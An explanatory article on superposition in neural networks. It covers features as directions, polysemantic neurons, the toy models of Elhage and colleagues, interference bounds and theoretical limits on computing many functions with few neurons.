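# Why superposition makes neural networks harder to interpret, and how their features might be recovered

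## Neurons, features and directions

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, by storing those properties as overlapping patterns across many neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations rather than from its outputs alone. Those computations need explaining because the training process, rather than an engineer, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers would like to find parts of a trained network that each mean something, and neurons are the obvious parts to try first.

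### What a layer computes

A network processes its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function called the nonlinearity. The output is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 3 and −4 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 on the inputs (2, 1), because 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. On the inputs (1, 2), the sum is −6 and the output is 0. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

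The activations of all m neurons in a layer on one input form the layer's activation vector, where m is the layer's width. One can picture this vector as a point in an m-dimensional activation space, with one axis for each neuron. The point's position contains everything the next layer receives from this one.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French or an edge in a picture curving to the left. This definition is loose, and researchers have not managed to tighten it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that made superposition a central topic, considers several definitions without committing to one. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that turning a feature up or down inside the network should change the behaviour that goes with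 it. This excludes information that is present in the activations but that the network never uses.

The usual proposal is that each feature has a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons that the feature adds to the activation vector when it is present. Take a layer with only two neurons. Suppose that "the text is French" adds (2, 1) to the activation vector for each unit of its strength, and that "the text is a recipe" adds (1, 1). A French recipe, with a value of 3 for the first feature and 2 for the second, then produces

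3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (8, 5).

The first neuron's activation of 8 isn't enough to determine the French and recipe values, since a text with a French value of 4 and no recipe would also produce it. Both values can be recovered from the two neurons together. A neuron in the next layer with weights 1 and −1 computes 8 − 5 = 3, the French value, and one with weights −1 and 2 computes −8 + 10 = 2, the recipe value. Finding these weights is easier when the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, because the weights for reading a feature are then the same as its direction.

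For any number of features n, which can be larger than m, the formula is

**a** = x₁**d**₁ + x₂**d**₂ + … + xₙ**d**ₙ

where **a** is the activation vector, xᵢ is the value of feature i on this input and **d**ᵢ is its direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activation vectors in trained networks have this form, at least approximately. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Whether a text is French is a complicated function of its letters, and Elhage and colleagues expect nearly all features to be nonlinear functions of the input.

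The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. There is also reason to expect this arrangement, because every layer begins by taking weighted sums. All the neurons in the next layer can therefore use a feature that lies along a direction immediately, whereas a network may need several layers to extract a feature stored nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues offer the intuition, without a proof, that nonlinear representations are possible but generally inefficient.

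The linear representation hypothesis has proved hard to test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which seem to lie on a circle. Hardly any observation could refute the weak version. Results also depend on the test. GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen" in one evaluation and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

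Lee and colleagues cite a more instructive case from work on the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small language model on records of games, then tested whether its activations encoded the state of the board. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a weighted sum of the activations. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly, but from the point of view of the player to move. An interpreter who fails to find a direction may therefore have looked for the wrong feature. This possibility is encouraging for anyone searching, but it also makes the hypothesis that features are directions hard to disprove.

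Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. Much of the work they survey assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, without testing it. Most methods for recovering features need something between the two versions of the hypothesis. Enough features must be directions for a sum of them to account for most of the activation vector.

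### Which directions to look along

If features are directions, an interpreter still has to know which ones, and even a space with only a few dimensions has infinitely many. The neuron axes are natural candidates in some parts of a network and arbitrary in others, depending on the nonlinearity.

ReLU acts on each number separately, so it treats the axes differently from other directions. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the activation space of such a layer changes the network. Elhage and colleagues call the layer's axes a privileged basis. They suggest that ReLU's different treatment of the axes may encourage features to line up with individual neurons during training, though it does not guarantee this.

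The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also contains a space without privileged axes. Its layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum that begins as the embedding of the input. Barez and colleagues describe the arithmetic. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both read the stream and add their output to it:

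new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The neurons are in the MLP. The MLP multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies the nonlinearity to each number, multiplies the new list by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

No such nonlinearity acts on the entries of the stream. If we multiply everything written to the stream by an invertible matrix M, and place the inverse M⁻¹ in front of every matrix that reads from it, the two cancel. The model gives the same output on every input, although the entries of its stream now hold different numbers. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings, and it carries over to the stream. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each reading, which limits M to rotations or something close to them, but that is still enough to make the axes arbitrary.) So it makes no sense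 to ask what the 200th entry of the residual stream means. To study the stream, an interpreter has to find meaningful directions another way, such as by subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman". For this reason, Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis.

### One neuron for each feature

A privileged basis makes possible a convenient case in which every feature has its own neuron. Each direction **d**ᵢ in the formula then has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so the neuron's activation equals the feature's value. A neuron that responds to only one property is called monosemantic.

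The best-studied examples come from InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten curve detectors in one of its early layers, which the network developed without being explicitly trained to detect curves. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, so as an image rotates, one gradually stops responding while the next starts.

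Researchers have done an unusual amount of work to support the claim that these neurons detect curves and nothing else. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) concentrates on a single neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases across the dataset. When the researchers adjusted an image step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, they got a curve every time. Drawings of curves in the orientation it detects raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without looking at the activations, and the groups separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron had fired. Olah and colleagues report that researchers also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it works, and that the copy behaved much like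 the original.

The neuron fires weakly far more often than strongly, and many of the images that make it fire weakly contain no obvious curve. When images are weighted by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they found that the human labeller had missed subtle curves in many images. They conclude that any second function must be rare, which doesn't rule one out.

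Monosemantic neurons would make a network much easier to interpret, because the weights between them could be interpreted too. In InceptionV1, early, crude curve detectors have strong positive weights to later detectors of the same orientation, and these weights are arranged in the shape of the curve. The later detectors feed into neurons for circles and spirals. Even in these early layers, though, matching each neuron to one feature gives an incomplete picture. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret also help to represent interpretable features.

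### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. A famous example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether a shared trait might explain the combination but rejected the idea, because images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork separately. They also explain that such neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which no one can consider individually.

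Polysemantic neurons have long seemed to be the norm in language models. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in these models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reviews similar earlier findings. A 2020 study of a small language model counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, and a 2023 study found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia family of models.

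In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to write both InceptionV1 papers and now works at the start-up Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. He now says 4e:55 detects a V-shaped contour. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face. The article also reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, and that with modern AI tools he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. For a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, he preliminarily estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's essay at length and considers it an important update,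 but warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

Whether a neuron is clean depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as a single concept with offshoots. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this sort of definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The new counts do make it hard to maintain that clean neurons are vanishingly rare in large language models, but they do not show that each feature has its own neuron. A neuron can have one main job while the feature behind that job also lies partly in a hundred other neurons, in which case a correct label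 for the neuron is still an incomplete account of the feature. The residual stream, moreover, has no privileged axes to label.

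## How a layer holds more features than neurons

In a layer with m neurons, at most m features can each have their own neuron. Using directions other than the neuron axes doesn't raise this limit by itself, because an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. Superposition works when those traces are small enough, or rare enough, that the features' values remain readable.

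### The two conditions

To measure how far two directions overlap, multiply their entries pairwise and add up the products. For directions of length 1 this number, the inner product, is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use it to define superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt the definition in their survey of the field. A set of features is in superposition under two conditions:

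1. Every feature in the set has a direction whose inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set is not zero.
2. A single readout recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

A readout, or decoder, is any function that estimates each feature's value from the activation vector. Its score on a feature is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A readout scores 1 if its estimates are perfect and 0 if it always returns the feature's average.

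The first condition separates superposition from polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. The second condition excludes directions so crowded that the features' values are lost. Both conditions can hold without crowding, as they do for the French and recipe features, which overlap even though there are only two of them in two dimensions. The case that matters for an interpreter has more readable features than dimensions.

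Suppose all directions have length 1 and we read feature i along its own direction. The result is

**d**ᵢ · **a** = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) xⱼ

where the first term is the value we want and the sum is the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call interference positive when it inflates the reading and negative when it deflates it. In the French and recipe example, weights that differed from the feature directions removed the interference completely. No choice of weights can do that for every combination of values once there are more features than dimensions.

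### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A plane has room for only a few nearly perpendicular directions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a short argument for why. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their inner product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/m. The inner product is therefore typically about 1/√m in size. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which puts the angle between the vectors within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

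Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, give a formula for how many random directions fit in a layer of width m if every pair must overlap by less than ε. With a probability above one half, all pairs stay within this limit as long as there are fewer than about 0.83 × e^(ε²m/4) directions. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees only 10 directions at a width of 1,000, which is useless because 1,000 exactly perpendicular ones would fit. It guarantees about 18,000 at a width of 4,000 and about 60 billion at 10,000. The number grows exponentially with the width, but halving ε requires four times the width to guarantee the same number of directions.

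Even when each pair of features overlaps only slightly, interference can add up if many features are active at once. Suppose 100 features are active in a layer 10,000 neurons wide, each with a value of 1 and an overlap of 0.01 with the feature we are reading. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the interference would reach 1, as strong as an active feature. For random directions the signs mostly cancel, and with k active features in a layer of width m, the sum is typically about √(k/m), or 0.1 here. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives bounds for this typical case that are much more lenient than bounds that must hold for the worst combination of features. Garg and colleagues prove that even for the worst combination, a layer can store exponentially many features, provided that few of them are active on any one input.

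### Two features in one number

Shi and colleagues illustrate the role of sparsity with the smallest possible case, a layer with one dimension that stores two independent features. Each feature is 1 with probability p = 0.01 and otherwise 0. The layer stores h = x₁ − x₂, so the two features have opposite directions, +1 and −1. A ReLU readout estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

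| Active features | Probability | h | Estimates of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First only | 0.0099 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Second only | 0.0099 | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The readout fails only in the last row, where the features cancel and it misses both. Each feature then has a squared error of 1, which happens once in 10,000 inputs, so the mean squared error is 0.0001 per feature and 0.0002 in total. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, which gives R² = 1 − 0.0001/0.0099, or about 0.99. Storing one feature exactly and always reading the other as 0 gives a squared error of 1 whenever the dropped feature is active. The mean is then 0.01, fifty times the total error from sharing. In general, the total mean squared error is 2p² for sharing and p for dropping a feature, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one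 half.

Without the ReLU, sharing has no such advantage. The best linear estimate of x₁ is h/2 + 0.01, which gives 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is. Its R² is 0.5 however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. The total error for the two features is 0.0099, the same as from storing one and always guessing the average of the other. Sharing therefore needs the ReLU as well as sparsity, because the ReLU discards the negative value that each feature produces in the reading of the other. The features must also never be negative, since otherwise h = −1 could mean either that the second feature is present or that the first is −1.

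Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, as opposed to linear superposition, where a linear readout is good enough. A linear probe on this layer would recover only half the variance of a feature that the network could read almost perfectly, so Shi and colleagues warn against treating a low probe score as evidence that a feature is absent.

### Three features in a plane

With two dimensions, a layer can hold three features by pointing their directions 120 degrees apart:

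**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−½, √3/2), **d**₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Each pair of directions has an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, its inner products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the features exactly at any strength.

When two features are active with strength t, each halves the other's reading. The three readings are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the ReLU readout finds the right features but underestimates both. When all three are active with equal strength, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activation vector that an empty input produces, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

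Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate the difference between a weak readout and lost information. They assign red, green and blue to the three directions. A dark red, with a third of the full amount of red, lands on the point (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. But if we allow only colours that mix at most two of the three, which excludes salmon and white, each point in the plane stands for exactly one colour. The halved readings in the two-feature case are therefore a fault of the simple readout, and a better one could correct them.

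### The least possible overlap

Opposite pairs and triangles are two of many possible arrangements. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, Shi and colleagues give a classical lower limit on the total squared overlap:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

The sum counts each pair twice. For five directions in a plane, the limit is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and a regular pentagon reaches it exactly. Each direction is 72 degrees from two of the others, with an inner product of about 0.31, and 144 degrees from the other two, with an inner product of about −0.81. The squares are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes 2 × (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5, and the five together contribute 7.5.

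The proof uses the n × n table of inner products between all the directions, including each direction with itself. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes). The eigenvalues add up to n, the sum of the table's diagonal. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, which is at least n²/m, reached when m eigenvalues equal n/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the squared inner products between different directions.

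When n is much larger than m, the limit implies an average squared overlap close to 1/m, which random directions already have. Arranging the directions carefully can therefore do little to reduce the total squared overlap, but it can determine which features overlap and whether the overlap is positive or negative.

The total is also a poor predictor of the errors a network will make, because these depend on which features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) distinguishes the potential interaction between two features, which their directions determine, from the effective interference, which also depends on how often and how strongly they are active together. If the five features of the pentagon are independent and each has p = 0.01, two or more of them are active on only about one input in a thousand.

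Features interfere with one another's readings even when only one is active. In the pentagon, a feature with a value of 1 produces readings of −0.81 for two of the other features and +0.31 for the remaining two. ReLU removes only the negative readings. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the positive ones too, but it also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by making the directions longer. Elhage and colleagues saw both the negative bias and the longer directions in networks that had learned the pentagon by themselves.

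### Superposition as a result of training

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce such arrangements on its own. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its true features, so they used artificial data with known features. Each input was a list of n feature values. Each value was 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a feature was active with probability p = 1 − S.

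The network had to squeeze this list **x** into m dimensions and then reconstruct it:

**h** = W**x**, **x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**).

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. Its transpose Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, and **b** is a list of biases. Training minimised the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

added up over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear version without the ReLU.

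In one set of runs, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. The linear network stored only the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones did so later. The overlapping features first formed opposite pairs, as in the two-in-one example, and other arrangements appeared as the network stored more features. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

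Elhage and colleagues examined how models represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, only the two most important were represented, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, the four most important formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth was still missing. At 90%, all five were represented, arranged as a pentagon.

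Much of this follows from the form of the loss, which is a sum of terms for inputs with no active features, one, two, and so on, each weighted by how often such inputs occur. When features are very sparse, the terms for zero and one active feature carry nearly all the weight. When only one feature is active, ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss, which favours storing features in opposite pairs. Positive interference still increases the loss, as does dropping a feature. Training balances the benefit of storing one more feature against the interference it adds.

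To find when superposition occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks either ignored that feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. Formulas they derived for the loss of each outcome supported this, because the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another where two of the loss curves cross.

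The calculation compared only a few solutions chosen in advance. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. He found that some solutions change smoothly into others, which explains a blurred region in the diagram. He also found an outcome the researchers had missed, in which the network gives both features nearly the same direction and can no longer tell them apart. This can happen when sparsity is low and both features are important.

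Scherlis and colleagues found a more exact condition for sharing dimensions in a related toy model, which Shi and colleagues review. The condition depends on a feature's kurtosis, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare, large deviations. When kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, the best solution lets features of middling importance share dimensions. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of about 98. The result assumes independent features and a quadratic loss, so the threshold of 3 may not apply to other networks.

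### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues also looked at what happens when all features are equally important and equally sparse. They trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |**d**ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (**d̂**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ)²

where |**d**ᵢ| is the length of the direction and **d̂**ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature that shares with nobody has D = 1. For a triangle, the formula gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

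The fractions clustered at particular values: ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms (two squares facing each other, one twisted by 45 degrees). Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. The network placed these small groups at right angles, so a feature interfered only with others in its group. Similar shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. The researchers thought this geometry might well be partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

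Later work supports that suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and colleagues' model tends to form one large block of overlapping features, where the original model forms small shapes. Correlations between features, which are very common in real data, also change the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together are placed at right angles if there is room, side by side if there isn't, and merged into one direction if space is tighter still. Features that never occur together tend to interfere, pointing in opposite directions where possible.

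Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" lined up with the months in which they usually appear. When "December" is present, it raises the reading for "Christmas", and since the two words often occur together, this interference helps more often than it adds noise. It also lets a linear readout work much better than in the two-in-one example, where the features were independent. But such a readout could work less well on an unusual combination, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July".

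Prieto and colleagues showed both strategies in a small experiment, training ReLU networks on twelve features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that followed the correlations. With six to ten, the features were arranged in opposite pairs instead, and ReLU filtered out the interference. With twelve, every feature had its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared.

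### How much carries over to real networks

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results of the 2022 experiment, so there is little doubt that small networks of this kind use superposition. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which findings would generalise to real networks. They expected to see superposition itself and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes and how these develop during training. In Redwood's replication, the diagrams of when features are in superposition looked quite different with other activation functions, which is another reason for caution.

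The main experiment shows that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. It cannot show how those features spread over individual neurons, because its middle layer, like the residual stream, has no privileged axes. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a version with a ReLU in the middle layer, using 10 features and 5 neurons. With dense features, the neurons were monosemantic. As sparsity increased, more of them became polysemantic, and a single network could contain both kinds.

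The researchers pointed out that copying the input in this version doesn't require a nonlinearity in the middle layer, so the extra ReLU only makes the task harder. When that layer had biases, training made them positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves numbers unchanged. The researchers therefore switched to computing absolute values, a task that needs the nonlinearity.

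## What it means to simulate a larger network

In their 2022 toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues described the list of n feature values as the activations of an imagined larger network, in which every feature has its own neuron. These imagined neurons are simulated neurons. They also suggest that the networks people train in practice are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

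The activations of the simulated neurons are the feature values x₁ to xₙ, which form a point **x** in a space with n coordinates. The physical layer contains only the activation vector **a**, which is the projection of this point onto m dimensions, like the shadow of a solid object on a wall. The interpreter sees only **a**, and many different points **x** have the same projection, as dark red and salmon did in the colour example. Knowing that few features are active at once narrows down the possible points.

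The connections between simulated neurons also have a counterpart in the physical network. Suppose the next layer multiplies **a** by a matrix W, and we read feature j of the result along a direction **r**ⱼ. Feature i then influences feature j with an effective weight of **r**ⱼ · W**d**ᵢ. In a network that only copies its features, the effective weights from the first feature should be (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, Elhage and colleagues write them as (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small. These extra weights, which the larger network doesn't have, make the simulation noisy.

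### Features as neurons of a larger model

The idea of a larger network also suggests a way to define a feature, as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in a range of vision models above some minimum size. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition in mind after finding problems with two others. Counting every function of the input as a feature would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", which seem less fundamental than cat and car. Requiring features to be understandable to people would exclude any chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold might have discovered before chemists did.

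Elhage and colleagues concede that this definition is slightly circular, and they describe a more serious difficulty in a footnote. Even arbitrarily large models may keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. As models grow, any given feature should eventually get its own neuron, as long as some features matter more than others, but there need not be a single model in which every feature has one. The larger network may therefore be impossible to train. They call the definition unhelpful for features seen only in superposition, which they consider much the more common case.

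The larger network isn't unique either. In the earlier example, "French" adds (2, 1) to the activation vector and "recipe" adds (1, 1). If each is either present or absent, one possible larger network has two simulated neurons, one for French and one for recipes. Another has three, for French texts that aren't recipes, recipes that aren't French, and French recipes, with (3, 2) as the direction of the last. Both reproduce every text's activation vector exactly. The three-neuron version is sparser, because at most one of its neurons is active at a time, but most people would find the two-neuron version more natural. Shi and colleagues make the general point that accurate reconstruction isn't enough to choose between different explanations of the same activations. Proving that an explanation is unique requires further assumptions, or more access to the network than a sample of its activations.

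In a toy model, researchers know the larger network's features because they generated the data from a list of them. Elhage and colleagues call superposition the "ground truth" of their model, not just a useful interpretation made afterward. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition cannot be measured exactly in real models, whose true features are unknown. For a language model, the larger network is a way of describing the model, and more than one description may fit its activations. Descriptions that fit equally well can still differ in how well they explain what the model does next. For example, if later layers treat a French recipe just as they treat French and recipes separately, a simulated neuron for French recipes adds nothing to the explanation.

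### From storing values to computing them

A neuron also applies a nonlinearity, so a layer that only stores n values does not yet simulate n neurons. For that, it must compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to do this with the absolute value, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

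Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. The network was

**h** = ReLU(W₁**x**), **y** = ReLU(W₂**h** + **b**),

and active features took random values between −1 and 1. With three features and six neurons, training produced the expected pairs of neurons. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before.

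When each feature was active on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron responded to only one feature. At 10%, a few neurons also responded to others, and at 3%, a small number responded to many of the less important features. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron appears to respond to one feature if one inspects only its strongest activations, but to several if one includes the weaker ones. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models.

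Some neurons had unequal weights for the two features they processed. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron with input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. If the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the activation is ½, and the neuron adds a correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference therefore affects the second output. Another neuron removes this interference by subtracting enough to make the total negative, which the final ReLU turns into zero.

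The experiment shows that training can find shared computation, but not how much a network gains from it. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses at different levels of sparsity can't be compared, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. A network without sharing would also lose little by ignoring the 80 features it couldn't compute, because the importance curve gives them only about 1% of the total importance.

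### Many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs a layer that computes far more functions than it has neurons. Its inputs are n features, each either 0 or 1, with at most k active together. The layer must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but doing this for every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

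In their construction, each neuron instead has a weight of 1 from every feature in a random subset, a weight of 0 from the rest, and a bias of −1. It fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each is connected to each feature with probability 0.05. Features A and B then share about 25 neurons, of which one or two are also connected to any given third feature C.

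| Active features | What the shared neurons of A and B do | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All output 1 | 1 |
| A and C | Only those also connected to C output 1 | 0.05 |
| A, B and C | Those also connected to C output 2, the rest 1 | 1.05 |
| C and D | Only those connected to both C and D output 1 | 0.0025 |

These are averages, and by chance some pairs will share fewer neurons or overlap more with a third feature. With the connection probability used in the proof, the error in a sufficiently large layer is almost certain to stay below a tolerance ε for every pair and every allowed input. For a fixed k, the required width grows only as (log n)⁸/ε². Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features (log₂ n)⁸ is already about 25 billion, so the theorem describes how the width grows but does not give a practical estimate of it.

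If the input features are in superposition, the layer must also read them from overlapping directions. The required width then grows roughly as √n, ignoring powers of log n.

In a deep network, errors can also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute with layers that clean up the interference. A network of width about n^(2/3) can then imitate a circuit with n gates per layer, using twice as many layers. This works for a fixed k and all but a negligible fraction of inputs, though Shi and colleagues note that the source offers only a proof sketch with draft supporting material. If trained networks clean up interference in a similar way, small changes to their activations should have little effect. Hänni and colleagues cite a study that found such insensitive regions in the language model GPT-2 small, and consider it weak evidence of this cleanup.

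### Computing costs more than storing

A layer of width m can store exponentially many features if few are active at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that it can compute far fewer. The proof covers two families of tasks. In one, the network receives features that are 0 or 1 and must output the AND of each pair in a specified list, in a specified order. In the other, it must rearrange its input features into a specified order. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, a network that can be set up to perform every task in one of these families has at most on the order of m²/log m outputs.

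The proof is simplest when the network's task is to rearrange features. There are n! ways to order n features, and the weights must determine which one the network carries out. This takes at least log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log₂ n. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights, so n log n can't exceed a constant times m². A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 8 bits per weight has 8 million bits, enough to specify an ordering of at most about 460,000 features. Adler and Shavit show that the limit keeps the same form even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, provided the fraction is below one half.

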